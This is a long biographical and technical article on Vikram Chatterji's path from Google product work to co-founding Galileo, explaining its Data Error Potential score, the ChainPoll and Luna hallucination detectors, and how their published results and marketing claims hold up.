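# Vikram Chatterji: from product manager at Google to co-founder of Galileo

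## Education and product work at Google, to February 2021

Vikram Chatterji is a product manager who co-founded Galileo, a company whose software measures whether AI systems work well. He was its chief executive until Cisco, the networking equipment maker, bought it in 2026, and he is now a product leader at Cisco, according to *Vikram Chatterji's Blog Posts*, his author page at Splunk, a Cisco subsidiary. Before Galileo, he spent roughly ten years in product jobs, including six at Google and only about two on language models.

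The fullest record of those years is Stackforce's *Vikram Chatterji*, a recruitment site's copy of the professional profile he wrote himself. Short biographies from other periods and remarks by one of his co-founders support parts of it, but its dates are less authoritative than a university's or an employer's records.

### From design school to Android

Chatterji grew up in India. Walden Catalyst, a Galileo investor, says in *Galileo Empowers Companies to Run Machine Learning Better, Faster* that his best friend in high school was Atindriyo Sanyal, later one of his two co-founders. From 2006 to 2010 he studied industrial design and human-computer interaction at the Indian Institute of Technology in Guwahati, earning a bachelor's degree. He spent one summer at a small firm in Paris that designed concept cars for Renault and Peugeot.

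Chatterji first worked with language software at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In the Stack Overflow Podcast episode *How to train your dream machine*, he says he wrote to a professor there about her work in education, and she invited him to come as an intern. He had never been to the United States. He joined the university's Language Technologies Institute and worked on a chatbot that helped children learn mathematics. In his profile, he calls the programs "cognitive tutor" tools and says several Pittsburgh schools tested them. Nobody called such programs language models yet, and he remembers the technology as "super primitive".

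He dates this internship to 2008 on the podcast and to the summer of 2009 in the profile. The later year is more likely because, according to the profile, he was in Paris in the summer of 2008. He also writes in the profile that he started a winter school between Carnegie Mellon and a university in Hyderabad. A mailing-list announcement on The Mail Archive invites Indian undergraduates to a Carnegie Mellon winter school in Hyderabad from 10 to 22 December 2009. His name is not in the announcement, but the date fits an internship a few months earlier.

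He returned to Carnegie Mellon for a master's degree at its School of Computer Science, which he lists under 2010 and 2011. In 2011 he also helped the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, design a system for collecting follow-up reports from heart patients by web and telephone. That August he joined MicroStrategy, which sells software for analysing business data, as an associate product manager in the first intake of its training scheme. A product manager decides what a product should do, for whom, and in what order engineers build it. Chatterji's product was the part of MicroStrategy's software that draws a company's data on maps.

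Google hired him in July 2013. He worked on three releases of Android, Google's operating system for phones, and on Android One, a line of phones that cost less than $100 and ran the latest version of Android. Google tried them first in India, Indonesia and the Philippines. He writes that the phones topped the online shops' sales lists for six months, but that "price was the primary differentiator and that's never enough".

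In July 2016 he left for Premise Data, a San Francisco start-up that sold economic statistics from places where official figures were slow or out of date. *SpaceX and Tesla backer just invested $50 million in this startup* (Rao, 2015) describes how Premise paid tens of thousands of local people to photograph food, cigarettes and other goods in shops and send in the pictures with the prices. The World Bank, its largest customer, used the service to check whether shopkeepers in the rural Philippines were collecting a new cigarette tax. Chatterji ran the mobile product, including the parts that identified and paid contributors. By his count, it reached more than 500,000 users in seven countries within a year of its launch in February 2017. He also worked with the Colombian government on tracking the Zika virus.

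Up to this point, his career had focused on cheap phones and mobile services for people in poorer countries. Product School's *Vikram Chatterji*, a speaker's biography from shortly afterwards, describes him as someone who builds products for the billion or so people then coming online in Asia, and does not mention AI.

### Payments, then language models

He returned to Google in February 2018 and moved to Singapore to work on its payments app for India. Google had launched the app as Tez on 18 September 2017 (Sengupta, 2017, *Introducing Tez*), and it later became Google Pay. It was meant to let people pay for things like vegetables or a bus fare with their phones instead of cash. Chatterji, who by his own dates arrived five months after the launch, calls himself an early member of the team and writes that the product grew from nothing to 100 million monthly users. The summary at the top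 of the Stackforce page credits him with leading the app to that figure.

Chatterji next worked on AI, in 2019 and 2020, as a founding member of a team at Google AI that built applications for particular industries. He writes that he led its product work, sales, partnerships and engineering. In *Galileo's GenAI Studio is taking model evals to the next level*, an interview in the technology newsletter Cerebral Valley, he says the team's customers were large companies in financial services, retail and health care, and those that ran contact centres.

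These companies had a lot of unstructured data, meaning data that is not stored in tables, such as documents, images and recordings. Chatterji says it made up roughly 80% of the data in the organisations he dealt with. Sanyal, in the Neon Show podcast episode *How to Solve AI's Biggest Problem*, says it makes up 99% of the world's data. Neither gives a source, and both were selling software for such data when they said this. They agree that most machine-learning tools of the time were for tables, so a bank could use them to predict defaults from a list of accounts but not to read its correspondence.

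In October 2018, Google researchers published BERT, a language model, which is a neural network trained on text. They hid some of the words in a large body of text and trained the network to predict them from the words on both sides. A network that does this well has learned a good deal about how words go together, so engineers can adapt it to a narrow task with far fewer examples than they would need to train one from scratch.

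Once engineers have adapted BERT to a task, it typically returns a category, such as "complaint" for a message or "surname" for a word, rather than writing answers as a chatbot does. It was also small. Sanyal estimates that the language models companies used in those years had 100 to 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), few enough to run, slowly, on an ordinary processor. Even so, Chatterji remembers his group as "one of the fringe teams" for using language models in business software at all.

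### Reading an identity document

Banks must establish who their customers are, a duty called Know Your Customer. At Google AI, Chatterji worked on models that analysed scans of the documents involved and picked out specific information, according to Pompliano (2023) in *Meet Yash Sheth, whose Galileo aims to improve A.I. modeling*. Google Cloud, which rents computing to companies, later put a product of this kind on general sale. Hawker (2022) describes it in *Google Cloud simplifies customer verification and benefits processing with Document AI*. That article appeared more than a year after Chatterji had left, so the product illustrates the task rather than his team's system.

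The input is a picture, for example of a driving licence. Optical character recognition software turns the picture into text and records where each word appears on the card. The next step is to work out which field each name, number or date belongs to. In Google Cloud's *Document AI for identity cards*, the fields to extract include the name, the document number and the date of birth. The bank's program receives both the recognised text and Google Cloud's "identity fields".

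A model like BERT can help in this second step. A licence usually has dates of birth, issue and expiry, all in the same format, which can be told apart only by the words and numbers around them.

To train the model, people mark the right answers, called labels, on a set of sample licences. Labelling is slow and expensive. Chatterji says that Google AI spent so much on it that it was "the bane of our existence". The engineers keep some of the labelled licences out of the training, run the finished model on them, and count how often its answers match the labels. This is a simple evaluation, a measurement of whether an AI system's output is good or bad for a given purpose.

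Four invented licences are enough to show how it can go wrong. The field is the date of birth.

| Licence | Printed on the card | Label | Model's output | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 April 1988 | 12 April 1988 | 12 April 1988 | Correct |
| B | 3 June 1991 | 3 June 1991 | 3 June 2024 (expiry) | Error |
| C | 20 January 1975 | 20 January 2016 (issue) | 20 January 1975 | Error |
| D | 9 September 1983 | 9 September 2023 (expiry) | 9 September 2023 (expiry) | Correct |

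The model scores two out of four against the labels, which is also its true score, but for a different set of cards. An engineer who checks the two mismatches will find that the model was wrong on B and that the person who labelled C made a mistake. The engineer has no reason to check D, where the model and the label are wrong in the same way, perhaps because many of the training labels were too, so only someone who looks at the card itself will catch that error.

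When the bank uses the model on new customers, it has no labels to check the results against, and a date of birth with one wrong digit looks as plausible as the right one. Google Cloud's product therefore let the bank have a person verify and correct the extracted fields before relying on them.

### "Yes, no, maybe"

Chatterji's teams did much of their checking by hand. He says on the Stack Overflow Podcast that they were "spending weeks in Google Sheets", reading what the models had returned and marking it "Yes, no, maybe". With BERT, the "responses" he mentions would mostly have been labels and extracted fields, like the ones on the licence, rather than the prose a chatbot writes.

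He complains that the teams had no metric for the quality of their data. A sheet of verdicts gives a rough score, but two reviewers may differ on what counts as a "no" and what counts as a "maybe", and an engineer can't tell from the sheet which of ten thousand examples to look at first. When the engineers retrain the model, its answers change and somebody has to read them again.

Chatterji told Cerebral Valley that the measures of data quality Galileo later built would have saved his Google team "hundreds of hours a month". He told Walden Catalyst that he and his co-founders had also struggled at Google and Uber to know which data to train a model on. By then he was running a company that sold a remedy, and the hours are his own estimate. Yash Sheth, the third founder, who had worked on speech recognition at Google, told Pompliano that building good models for companies was "extremely manual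 and slow", but he had the same commercial interest. Their general account is easier to accept than the figure, because reading model output by hand was ordinary practice at the time and Google Cloud built a human check into the product it went on to sell.

### How long he worked on AI at Google

By his own dates, Chatterji worked at Google for six years in two periods, from July 2013 to July 2016 and from February 2018 to February 2021, with Premise in between. He worked on Android in the first period and began the second in payments, and he places the BERT work in 2019 and 2020. These dates contradict Splunk's biography, which says he "spent a decade leading Product Management at Google AI".

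Other evidence favours the shorter version. The biography at Product School gives the same order of jobs, with a year and a half at Premise, and it dates from before Galileo, when he had no AI company to promote. Sanyal, who knew him throughout, recalls on The Neon Show that he worked on Google Pay and then "did a bunch of AI work". The decade in the Splunk text may mistakenly cover his whole career as a product manager, since he left Google nine and a half years after starting at MicroStrategy.

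Chatterji's own dates are also imprecise. On the podcast, he says he was heading product management at Google in "like 2017/2018", working with customers who wanted AI for their documents. But according to his profile, he was at Premise for all of 2017, and BERT did not come out until autumn 2018.

His rank at Google AI is less clear than the dates. He told Cerebral Valley that he was "heading up product management at Google AI", which a reader could take to mean the whole organisation. Walden Catalyst says he headed "a product management team" there. The profile gives his title as product management lead, and the industry team is the only AI group he mentions in it. It seems more likely that he led one team, because he had moved from payments a year or two before.

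Chatterji has said of language models that he and his co-founders "had worked on this stuff for over a decade". His own work in that period consisted of a summer at Carnegie Mellon and, ten years later, the work with BERT. He left Google in February 2021 to start Galileo with Sanyal and Sheth.

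## Founding Galileo and finding errors in training data, 2021 to 2022

Both of Chatterji's co-founders were engineers. Sanyal, a high school friend of Chatterji's, moved to the United States in 2011 for a master's degree at the University of California, Los Angeles. He then joined the team behind Siri, Apple's voice assistant, when it had 30 to 35 people. On The Neon Show, he says he stayed about five years and worked on knowledge graphs, the networks of facts that Siri drew on. *Managing ML Pipelines* (Orr, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial for database researchers, includes a biography that lists him as the founding engineer of SiriKit, Siri's interface for other software.

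At Uber, Sanyal became a technical lead on Michelangelo, the platform that runs the company's models for prices, arrival times and demand. He worked on its feature store, a database that supplies the models with up-to-date numbers, such as how many rides a customer has taken in the past week. If a number is out of date, the model bases its decision on a false figure. Sanyal says this taught him how much damage bad data can do.

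Sheth ran Google's speech recognition platform and worked on the version Google sold to other companies, according to Datanami's *Galileo Emerges from Stealth with Collaborative MLOps Platform* (2022). SiliconANGLE's *Galileo exits stealth mode with $5.1M in funding* (2022) mistakenly swaps the two engineers' employers, placing Sanyal at Google and Sheth at Uber.

Chatterji became chief executive, Sheth chief operating officer and Sanyal chief technology officer. Carbonara, Rastogi and colleagues at Citi Ventures, a later investor, give these titles in *Investing in Galileo, the Leading Gen AI Testing and Monitoring Platform*. Sanyal wrote the first version of the software, and the company started in his garage, with a small table and a heater. He remembers Chatterji as "very gung-ho" about starting a company. Chatterji dealt with investors and the press, and told Walden Catalyst that he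 and his co-founders had known two of its partners "since day one". He also helped write the company's first research paper.

Chatterji also named the company, more or less by accident. While Sanyal was still at Uber, Chatterji sent him a photograph of a dashboard he had drawn on a whiteboard, with "Galileo" written across the top. Sanyal asked whether he had already named the company. Chatterji said he had only wanted a historical figure to go with Michelangelo, the name of Uber's machine learning platform.

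### Where the idea came from

Chatterji most often says that the idea for Galileo came from his customers at Google. Large companies had unstructured data "just lying around", according to VentureBeat's *Galileo looks to improve unstructured data for machine learning*, and asked him how to use it. His teams could use off-the-shelf models, but checking and cleaning the data took 80 to 90% of the work, and most of the tools on sale were for tabular data.

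Pompliano's profile of Sheth gives a different starting point. By her account, the founders had known about the problem for years but began to think about solutions in 2020, when the pandemic put many models out of date at once. Teams had to retrain them quickly on new data, but the process was slow. This problem is called drift: the world has changed since the data a model learned from was collected. It affects tables as much as documents.

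Sanyal gives the most detailed account. He says the founders first worked on data infrastructure for machine learning in general, then decided that the unsolved problem was trust, meaning how to tell whether a model's output is good or bad. He built a prototype that ran a series of checks on a model before a company used it. In late 2020 or early 2021, they showed it to Chris Ré, a computer science professor at Stanford, whom they reached through a friend of Chatterji's. Ré liked it and told them to do it for language models. Sanyal remembers asking what a language model was.

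Other evidence supports the link with Ré. On his web page, *startup advising*, he lists Galileo among the companies whose founders "trusted me to help before they formed their companies". He isn't neutral, because he also writes that he built and owns Factory, which apparently led Galileo's first funding round. But Sanyal also wrote the 2021 tutorial with two researchers Ré was advising. In it, Orr and colleagues argue that feature stores suit tables but can't properly manage embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents a word, a document or an image. For example, a feature store can count the empty cells in a column, but that count doesn't show whether an embedding's meaning has changed. Chatterji made a similar complaint about tools for tables. As a founder of Galileo, Sanyal had an interest in this argument, but his four co-authors were at Stanford and Apple.

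All three founders say the difficulty lay in the data rather than the model, and that people were dealing with it by hand. They differ over how much Google influenced the company's direction. Chatterji gives his work there most of the credit. Sanyal traces the problem of measurement to Uber and the choice of language models to Stanford, and treats Google only as the place where Chatterji had worked. Chatterji had spent a year or more on BERT by then, so Ré's suggestion can't have been as strange to him as it was to Sanyal. Still, the founders would hardly have begun with general data infrastructure if his time at Google had already settled the company's direction. It seems likely that Chatterji became frustrated with the problem at Google and that Ré helped turn that frustration into a plan.

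Sources also differ slightly on the founding date. Chatterji told Cerebral Valley it was February 2021, while VentureBeat says late 2021. The tutorial still listed Sanyal at Uber in August 2021, though he may have written his biography months before. The earlier date is more plausible, since by December six people at Galileo had written a paper using data from two large companies.

Sanyal says the founders spent most of the first year finding out what to build. They talked to hundreds of people, many of them in New York coffee shops, took notes by hand and threw away most of their prototypes. They also asked data science teams at banks such as Capital One about their daily work. The first customers were mostly start-ups that made software for contact centres, and the first big customer was a large American bank.

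### What the first product did

Suppose a bank wants to sort customers' messages by subject. Its data scientists train a small language model on thousands of messages that people have already labelled. The model goes through the whole set several times, and after each pass, called an epoch, it usually predicts the labels better.

To use Galileo, a data scientist added a few lines of code to the training program. While the model trained, the software logged every message, its label and the probability the model gave to each possible label. It also stored the embeddings and plotted them on a map, where messages that the model represented similarly appeared close together. A cluster far from the rest might contain garbled text or messages in another language.

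After training, the data scientist got a table of all the messages. Each row had the label, the model's prediction and a score for how badly the example fitted, and the worst examples came first, according to Galileo's *Dataset View*. The data scientist could then correct a label, delete the message or add more like it, and retrain the model. The sorting showed which messages to read first, which Chatterji's spreadsheets at Google had not done.

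### Data Error Potential

Galileo named the score Data Error Potential, or DEP. Gomes Selman (2023), one of its engineers, gives the basic formula in *Introducing Data Error Potential (DEP) Metric*. For each example and each epoch, the software takes the probability of the given label and subtracts the highest probability of any other label. The result is the margin. It averages the margins over all the epochs and converts the average to a scale from 0 to 1:

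DEP = (1 − average margin) / 2

An example scores 0 if the model assigns 100% probability to the example's label from the start, and 1 if the model always assigns 100% probability to a different label.

In this invented example, a bank labels messages "lost card", "fees" or "exchange rate". Somebody has correctly labelled "My card was stolen this morning" as "lost card", but has put "I left my card on the train" under "fees" when it should also be "lost card".

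| Epoch | Stolen card: given label | Stolen card: best other label | Margin | Train: given label (wrong) | Train: best other label | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.70 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.75 | −0.55 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Average | | | 0.60 | | | −0.30 |

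The stolen card gets a DEP of (1 − 0.60) / 2 = 0.20. The card on the train gets (1 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.65, so it ranks higher on the list.

In the second epoch, the model has seen many correctly labelled messages about missing cards, so it gives "lost card" a probability of 0.80 for the one about the train. By the fourth, it has started to memorise the wrong label. Someone who looked only at the finished model would see its prediction match the label and miss the error, but the average across epochs still reflects the earlier disagreement.

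The method came from academic research. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced the averaged margin in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*. Their example is a picture of a bird labelled as a dog. Training on that picture pushes the model towards "dog", while training on the other birds pushes it towards "bird". They calculated the margin from the model's raw scores instead of probabilities. On one standard image dataset, removing the 13% of examples their method flagged lowered the model's error rate by 1.2 percentage points.

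Galileo's documentation lists additions to the basic formula, including comparisons with neighbouring examples and the results of several simpler models, but it doesn't give enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the full score.

A high DEP doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because the message may be unusual or fall between two subjects. In one test by Pleiss and colleagues, on images with many deliberately wrong labels, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative average margin. Galileo therefore had a separate list of probable labelling mistakes, which combined DEP with a count of the labels that the model most often confused. Galileo's *Likely Mislabeled* describes a slider that adjusted this list between catching as many wrong labels as possible and raising as few false alarms as possible. A bank that had time to recheck 200 messages could move the slider until the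 list had 200.

### How well it found errors

The best early evidence is the founders' own paper, *Fix your Models by Fixing your Datasets* (Sanyal, Epstein and colleagues, 2021), with Chatterji as third author. The paper tested an earlier method related to DEP. Like DEP, this method compared the model's predictions with the given labels, but it used a single late epoch rather than an average across epochs.

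They took two public collections of text and changed 10% of the labels at random. The method found 98.9% of the wrong labels in one and 99.5% in the other. They then tried data with real mistakes from two Fortune 500 financial technology companies. Paid workers relabelled the examples to establish which were wrong, and the method found 382 of 412 errors (92.7%) in one set and 101 of 117 (86.3%) in the other. The paper puts the second set's error rate at 33%, which implies it had only about 350 examples.

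The lower figures matter most to a customer because people make systematic mistakes. Someone who misreads an instruction will mislabel every similar case. When labellers keep repeating a mistake, as with the expiry dates on the driving licences, the model learns it too and the margins look normal. Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that these systematic errors are harder to find than random noise.

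They don't report how many correct labels the method flagged by mistake. This matters because a program that flagged every label would find 100% of the errors without saving any work. Galileo's documentation describes a test of DEP on banking messages with deliberately added errors. DEP found 99.2% of the errors in one run and 89.0% in another, while the model's ordinary confidence score found 87.5% and 64.9%. DEP was clearly better at catching errors, but the documentation also omits the number of false alarms for both methods.

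The paper also dealt with the cost of labelling. The team trained a model on 1,000 labelled comments, then added 300 more. When the 300 were chosen at random, the model's score rose from 0.42 to 0.44. When the software chose them, either because the model was most certain about them or because they covered the widest range of comments, the score rose to 0.52.

### "10x faster"

Galileo (2022) announced the company on 3 May 2022, claiming that data scientists could find and fix data errors "10x faster". By November, the headline of Walden Catalyst's *New Investment* (2022), a copy of the company's press release, was instead about "better" models 10x faster. The same release said the product cut dataset curation from weeks to minutes, which would be far more than a tenfold reduction, since a single 40-hour week is 240 times as long as ten minutes.

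No published test supports any of these figures. The 2021 paper has no timings. The closest evidence is a demonstration by Gomes Selman, in *Improving Your ML Datasets With Galileo, Part 1*, on a public set of 18,000 newsgroup posts. He reports fixing 6.5% of the data "within 10 minutes" and improving the model's performance by 7.24%. But nobody did the same job by hand for comparison, and many of the bad posts were empty, so a one-line script would have found them. He first showed that correcting the training data alone gave some improvement, then also corrected the data on which he tested the model.

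Customers quoted in the November press release reported better models. An engineer at Enterpret said Galileo had raised the F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, by ten percentage points. But the company chose which customers to quote, and none of them said how long the work took before and after using Galileo. A sorted list plausibly saves time over an unsorted spreadsheet, but the tenfold figure is a marketing claim.

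### The first two funding rounds

Galileo announced a $5.1 million seed round, a start-up's first substantial investment, in the same week of May 2022. The Factory led the round, and Anthony Goldbloom, who co-founded the data science site Kaggle, also invested. The money was for hiring in every department and for research and development, according to DBTA's *Galileo Emerges from Stealth with its Machine Learning Intelligence Platform*. The product was still in a private trial. Half of the team were researchers, and the other half built systems to run the calculations quickly on millions of examples.

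On 1 November, Galileo raised $18 million in a Series A round led by Battery Ventures, bringing its total funding to $23.1 million. Walden Catalyst also invested, and its founder, Lip-Bu Tan, joined the board with Dharmesh Thakker of Battery. Chatterji said the company would spend the money on hiring more engineers and sales staff and on extending the product from text to images. Galileo also released a free edition for individual data scientists, hoping they would later want the paid one at work.

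Galileo's business was small. In *It's All About the Data*, which explains Battery's investment, Thakker, Dayan and Mendel (2022) write of "a handful of early adopters". Sanyal told TechCrunch that customers were paying to use Galileo for tasks such as detecting hate speech and working out why people were calling a contact centre, but he declined to give revenue. TechCrunch's *MLOps platform Galileo lands $18M to launch a free service* reports that the company had 14 staff in May and just over 20 in November.

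## Turning to hallucinations and generative AI, 2023 to 2024

Users never saw the output of most of the small models that Galileo's first customers trained. In a chatbot, for example, ordinary code used the model's label to decide what to do next. On The Neon Show, Sanyal estimates that perhaps 1% of customers used models that wrote text, and he remembers that these "could barely talk". ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, wrote fluent answers directly to the user.

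Basta and Vitus (2024) point out in *Announcing our investment in Galileo* that written text, unlike a label, can seldom be judged simply right or wrong. Data Error Potential, Galileo's score for finding bad labels, didn't help customers who used OpenAI's models, because they had no labels and couldn't watch the training. Many also used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a company's files for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. A bad answer could then come from the search, the files, the wording of the request or the model.

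Chatterji said on The Stack Overflow Podcast that customers began bringing him this problem around mid-2023. He said GenAI Studio, the product that dealt with it, launched around the same time, so the requests probably started somewhat earlier. He said the product brought in about 90% of revenue by spring 2024, but didn't give the total.

Chatterji credits customers for Galileo's turn to generative AI. Basta and Vitus, whose firm invested in Galileo, trace it to his years at Google, where they say he had already found that nobody could properly evaluate models that generate text. But his work with BERT was mostly about labels and extracted fields. He brought with him from Google the question of how to tell good output from bad, but Galileo needed new methods to answer it.

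### Asking a judge five times

A hallucination is a statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the material the model was given. *ChainPoll* (Friel and Sanyal, 2023), published in October 2023, describes Galileo's method for finding hallucinations. The method uses an LLM judge, a large language model that grades another model's output. The judge was GPT-3.5, then the standard model in ChatGPT.

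The software gives the judge an answer and any documents the answer was based on, then prompts it to reason step by step before giving a yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer contains a hallucination. It usually does this five times, and the verdicts can differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. The score is the share of "yes" verdicts.

Suppose a bank's help page reads: "Replacement cards arrive within five working days. The first replacement each year is free. Later ones cost £10." The bank's chatbot tells a customer: "Your new card will arrive within five working days, free of charge." The judge might respond like this:

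| Call | Reasoning, in short | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The delivery time is right, but only the first replacement is free | Yes |
| 2 | Both claims appear on the page | No |
| 3 | "Free of charge" leaves out the £10 for later cards | Yes |
| 4 | The page mentions five days and a free replacement | No |
| 5 | Nothing shows that this is the customer's first replacement | Yes |

The score is 3/5, or 0.6. A single call would have returned "yes" or "no" by chance, but the bank can see from 0.6 that the answer is doubtful and worth checking. Repeating the call only averages out random errors, so if the judge misreads the page the same way every time, all five verdicts will agree and be wrong.

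One version of ChainPoll checks an answer against documents, and another checks it against the judge model's general knowledge. Both show the user the judge model's reasoning as an explanation. Friel and Sanyal concede that this text may not reflect how the model reached its verdict, but argue that a correct argument is still useful.

### The 2023 results

Friel and Sanyal tested ChainPoll on four sets of questions. The first was about Covid-19 and came with retrieved passages to answer from. The second required reasoning over a passage, such as finding two numbers and subtracting one from the other. The third was trivia, and the fourth was requests people wrote for a chat assistant. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the answers.

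They measured each method by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen answer with a hallucination higher than a randomly chosen answer without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

| Method | How it scores an answer | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ChainPoll | Share of "yes" verdicts after reasoning | 0.781 |
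| SelfCheck-BertScore | Generates 20 more answers and compares their meaning with the first | 0.673 |
| SelfCheck-NGram | Does the same, but compares the words | 0.644 |
| G-Eval | Averages a model's ratings from 1 to 5 | 0.579 |
| Pseudo-entropy | Measures how uncertain a model is about each word | 0.550 |
| GPTScore | Measures how probable a model finds the text | 0.524 |

Much of ChainPoll's lead came from the wording of its instructions. When Friel and Sanyal replaced them with an ordinary request to reason step by step, the score on the number passages fell from 0.794 to 0.537, barely better than guessing.

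The labels were a weakness. Only GPT-4 checked the answers in the Covid-19 and trivia sets for hallucinations, and it may miss some of the same errors as GPT-3.5, since OpenAI made both. Friel and Sanyal report that GPT-4 disagreed with human annotators no more often than the annotators disagreed with one another, but they give no figures. ChainPoll scored lowest, at 0.697, on the chat requests, the set for which they had used human annotators.

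### Luna, a small model that only evaluates

A large language model used as a judge has to read the documents and write out its reasoning for every answer it checks. In *Luna*, Belyi, Friel and colleagues (2024) calculated the cost for a company that checks ten answers a second, each with about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to read.

| Method | Cost per month | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
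| GPT-3.5, asked once | $59,616 | 2.5 seconds |
| ChainPoll with three verdicts | $75,168 | 3.0 seconds |
| Luna | $1,750 | 0.23 seconds |

The repeated verdicts raise the bill by only about a quarter, because OpenAI charged once for reading the documents and the three verdicts ran at the same time. Most of the expense comes from using a large model. The delay matters when a company wants to stop a bad answer before the customer sees it, because every customer then has to wait for the judge's verdicts.

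Luna is a 440-million-parameter model built on DeBERTa, a descendant of the BERT models Chatterji had worked with at Google. Galileo started with a version that could already judge whether one statement follows from another, then trained it further. Luna estimates the probability that the documents support each token of an answer, but doesn't generate text itself.

Long documents don't fit into the model in one piece, so the software cuts them into windows and puts the question and the whole answer into each. Suppose the bank's delivery times and prices are in different windows. With the tokens grouped into phrases, Luna's output might be:

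| Part of the answer | Support in window 1 | Support in window 2 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "within five working days" | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| "free of charge" | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The software keeps the highest value for each part, because a claim needs support from only one place. It then takes the lowest of those values, because one unsupported claim is enough to make an answer a hallucination. Here the lowest is 0.35, so the probability of a hallucination is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. A program that judged each window as a whole would have found part of the answer unsupported in both, even if the answer had been entirely correct.

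Belyi and colleagues trained Luna on about 75,000 questions and answers from customer support, finance, medicine, law and general knowledge. GPT-4 Turbo labelled which sentences in the answers the documents supported, so Luna learned to reproduce a much larger model's judgments. On test questions from the same collection, also labelled by GPT-4 Turbo, Luna's AUROC was 0.80, against 0.74 for ChainPoll and 0.66 for a single question to GPT-3.5. A version trained without financial examples scored only 0.64 on finance, where the answers often depend on tables.

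Chatterji announced Luna in June 2024. In *Meet Galileo Luna*, Chatterji (2024) claimed that it was 97% cheaper and 11 times faster than GPT-3.5, which matches the paper's estimates. He recommended that people still check some of the results. Luna has too little world knowledge to catch a false statement without documents to compare it with.

### Tests with human labels

In 2024, Belyi and colleagues ran ChainPoll and Luna on a harder test, RAGTruth, a public collection of 18,000 answers that human annotators checked for hallucinations. Its usual measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that contain a hallucination) with recall (the share of hallucinated answers that the method flags).

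In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) compared their own detector with those results. They work at KR Labs and the Vienna University of Technology, not at Galileo. Their larger model has 396 million parameters, slightly fewer than Luna, and also marks unsupported tokens.

| Method | Questions | Reviews written from business data | News summaries | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChainPoll with GPT-3.5 | 40.5 | 49.6 | 46.9 | 46.7 |
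| GPT-3.5, asked once | 30.8 | 77.4 | 37.1 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, asked once | 45.6 | 78.3 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Luna | 51.3 | 75.9 | 52.5 | 65.4 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained for the task | 68.2 | 88.1 | 59.1 | 78.7 |
| LettuceDetect, larger model | 70.2 | 88.5 | 59.7 | 79.2 |

Overall, ChainPoll did worse than asking the same model once. It was better on questions and summaries, but on the reviews it caught only 35% of the answers with hallucinations. Luna beat GPT-4 Turbo by two points at a small fraction of the cost. But Luna's precision was 52.7%, so nearly half of its warnings were false alarms.

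LettuceDetect scored 13.8 points higher than Luna, but the comparison wasn't equal. Kovács and Recski trained their model on RAGTruth's training examples, as did the team behind the Llama model, while Luna was trained only on Galileo's collection of questions. Kovács and Recski also took Luna's score from Galileo's paper instead of running the model themselves. Even so, they showed that a model of Luna's size could do much better with suitable training.

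They gave their models away, and others have built on the work. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026), for example, describes versions for Danish and Icelandic. Galileo supplied Luna only to customers, so it was hard for anyone else to check.

### Later versions

Galileo replaced Luna with a larger model, Luna-2, in 2025. In *Luna-2*, Goel, Dsouza and colleagues (2026) describe versions of the model with 3 and 8 billion parameters, built on open models such as Meta's Llama. Luna-2 takes a question, such as whether the documents support an answer, and outputs a single token, "true" or "false". If it gives "true" a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Each kind of check has its own small add-on to the shared model, so one processor can run hundreds of different checks.

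Goel and colleagues, all at Galileo, report that a typical check takes about 150 milliseconds, compared with 3 seconds for GPT-4.1, and costs less than one-eightieth as much. Sanyal said on The Neon Show that it takes 100 milliseconds or less, which the paper supports for short texts on a fast processor. Even the smaller model took 6 seconds to process 100,000 tokens on the same hardware.

The accuracy scores are weak evidence of how many hallucinations Luna-2 catches. On checking answers against documents, Luna-2 had an F1 of 0.95, and ChainPoll with GPT-4.1 had 0.96. The documents supported 88% of the test answers, so if the score treats "supported" as the positive class, a program that approved every answer would get about 0.94. Three of the seven base models that Goel and colleagues tried had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.87, roughly what such a program would produce.

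*Luna-2*, Galileo's 2025 product page, made more modest claims. It gave Luna-2 an accuracy of 0.88, behind GPT-4o at 0.94 and GPT-4o mini at 0.90. It also listed the same price for Luna-2 and GPT-4o mini, two cents per million tokens, so by Galileo's own figures Luna-2's only advantage over GPT-4o mini was speed.

Splunk has continued the Luna line. Its *Agent and model evaluation* presents Luna as the company's small evaluation model, and its *Eval-G1 evaluation models* describes what appears to be the same design under a new name. Splunk advertises verdicts in about a third of a second, for up to 98% less than the cost of a large judge model.

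### "Almost like a lie detector"

On The Stack Overflow Podcast, Chatterji said that Galileo's hallucination metrics were "not a fact-checker" but "almost like a lie detector on the model", because they showed how confused the model was when it answered. He compared the model to a person bluffing about quantum computing. He said one set of the metrics had "around 85% correlation with human feedback".

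The comparison fits Galileo's uncertainty score, which came from the pseudo-entropy in the 2023 paper. Pseudo-entropy was one of the weakest methods in that paper, with an AUROC of 0.550. OpenAI didn't release GPT-3.5's probabilities at the time, so Friel and Sanyal used an older model's probabilities for the same text. The score therefore didn't measure the uncertainty of the model that had answered. Uncertainty also doesn't reliably indicate error, since a model can give a false statement a high probability or be uncertain only about how to word a true one. ChainPoll and Luna, which worked much better, are closer to the fact-checker that Chatterji said he wasn't offering, because they compare an answer's claims with documents or, in one version of ChainPoll, with the judge model's own knowledge.

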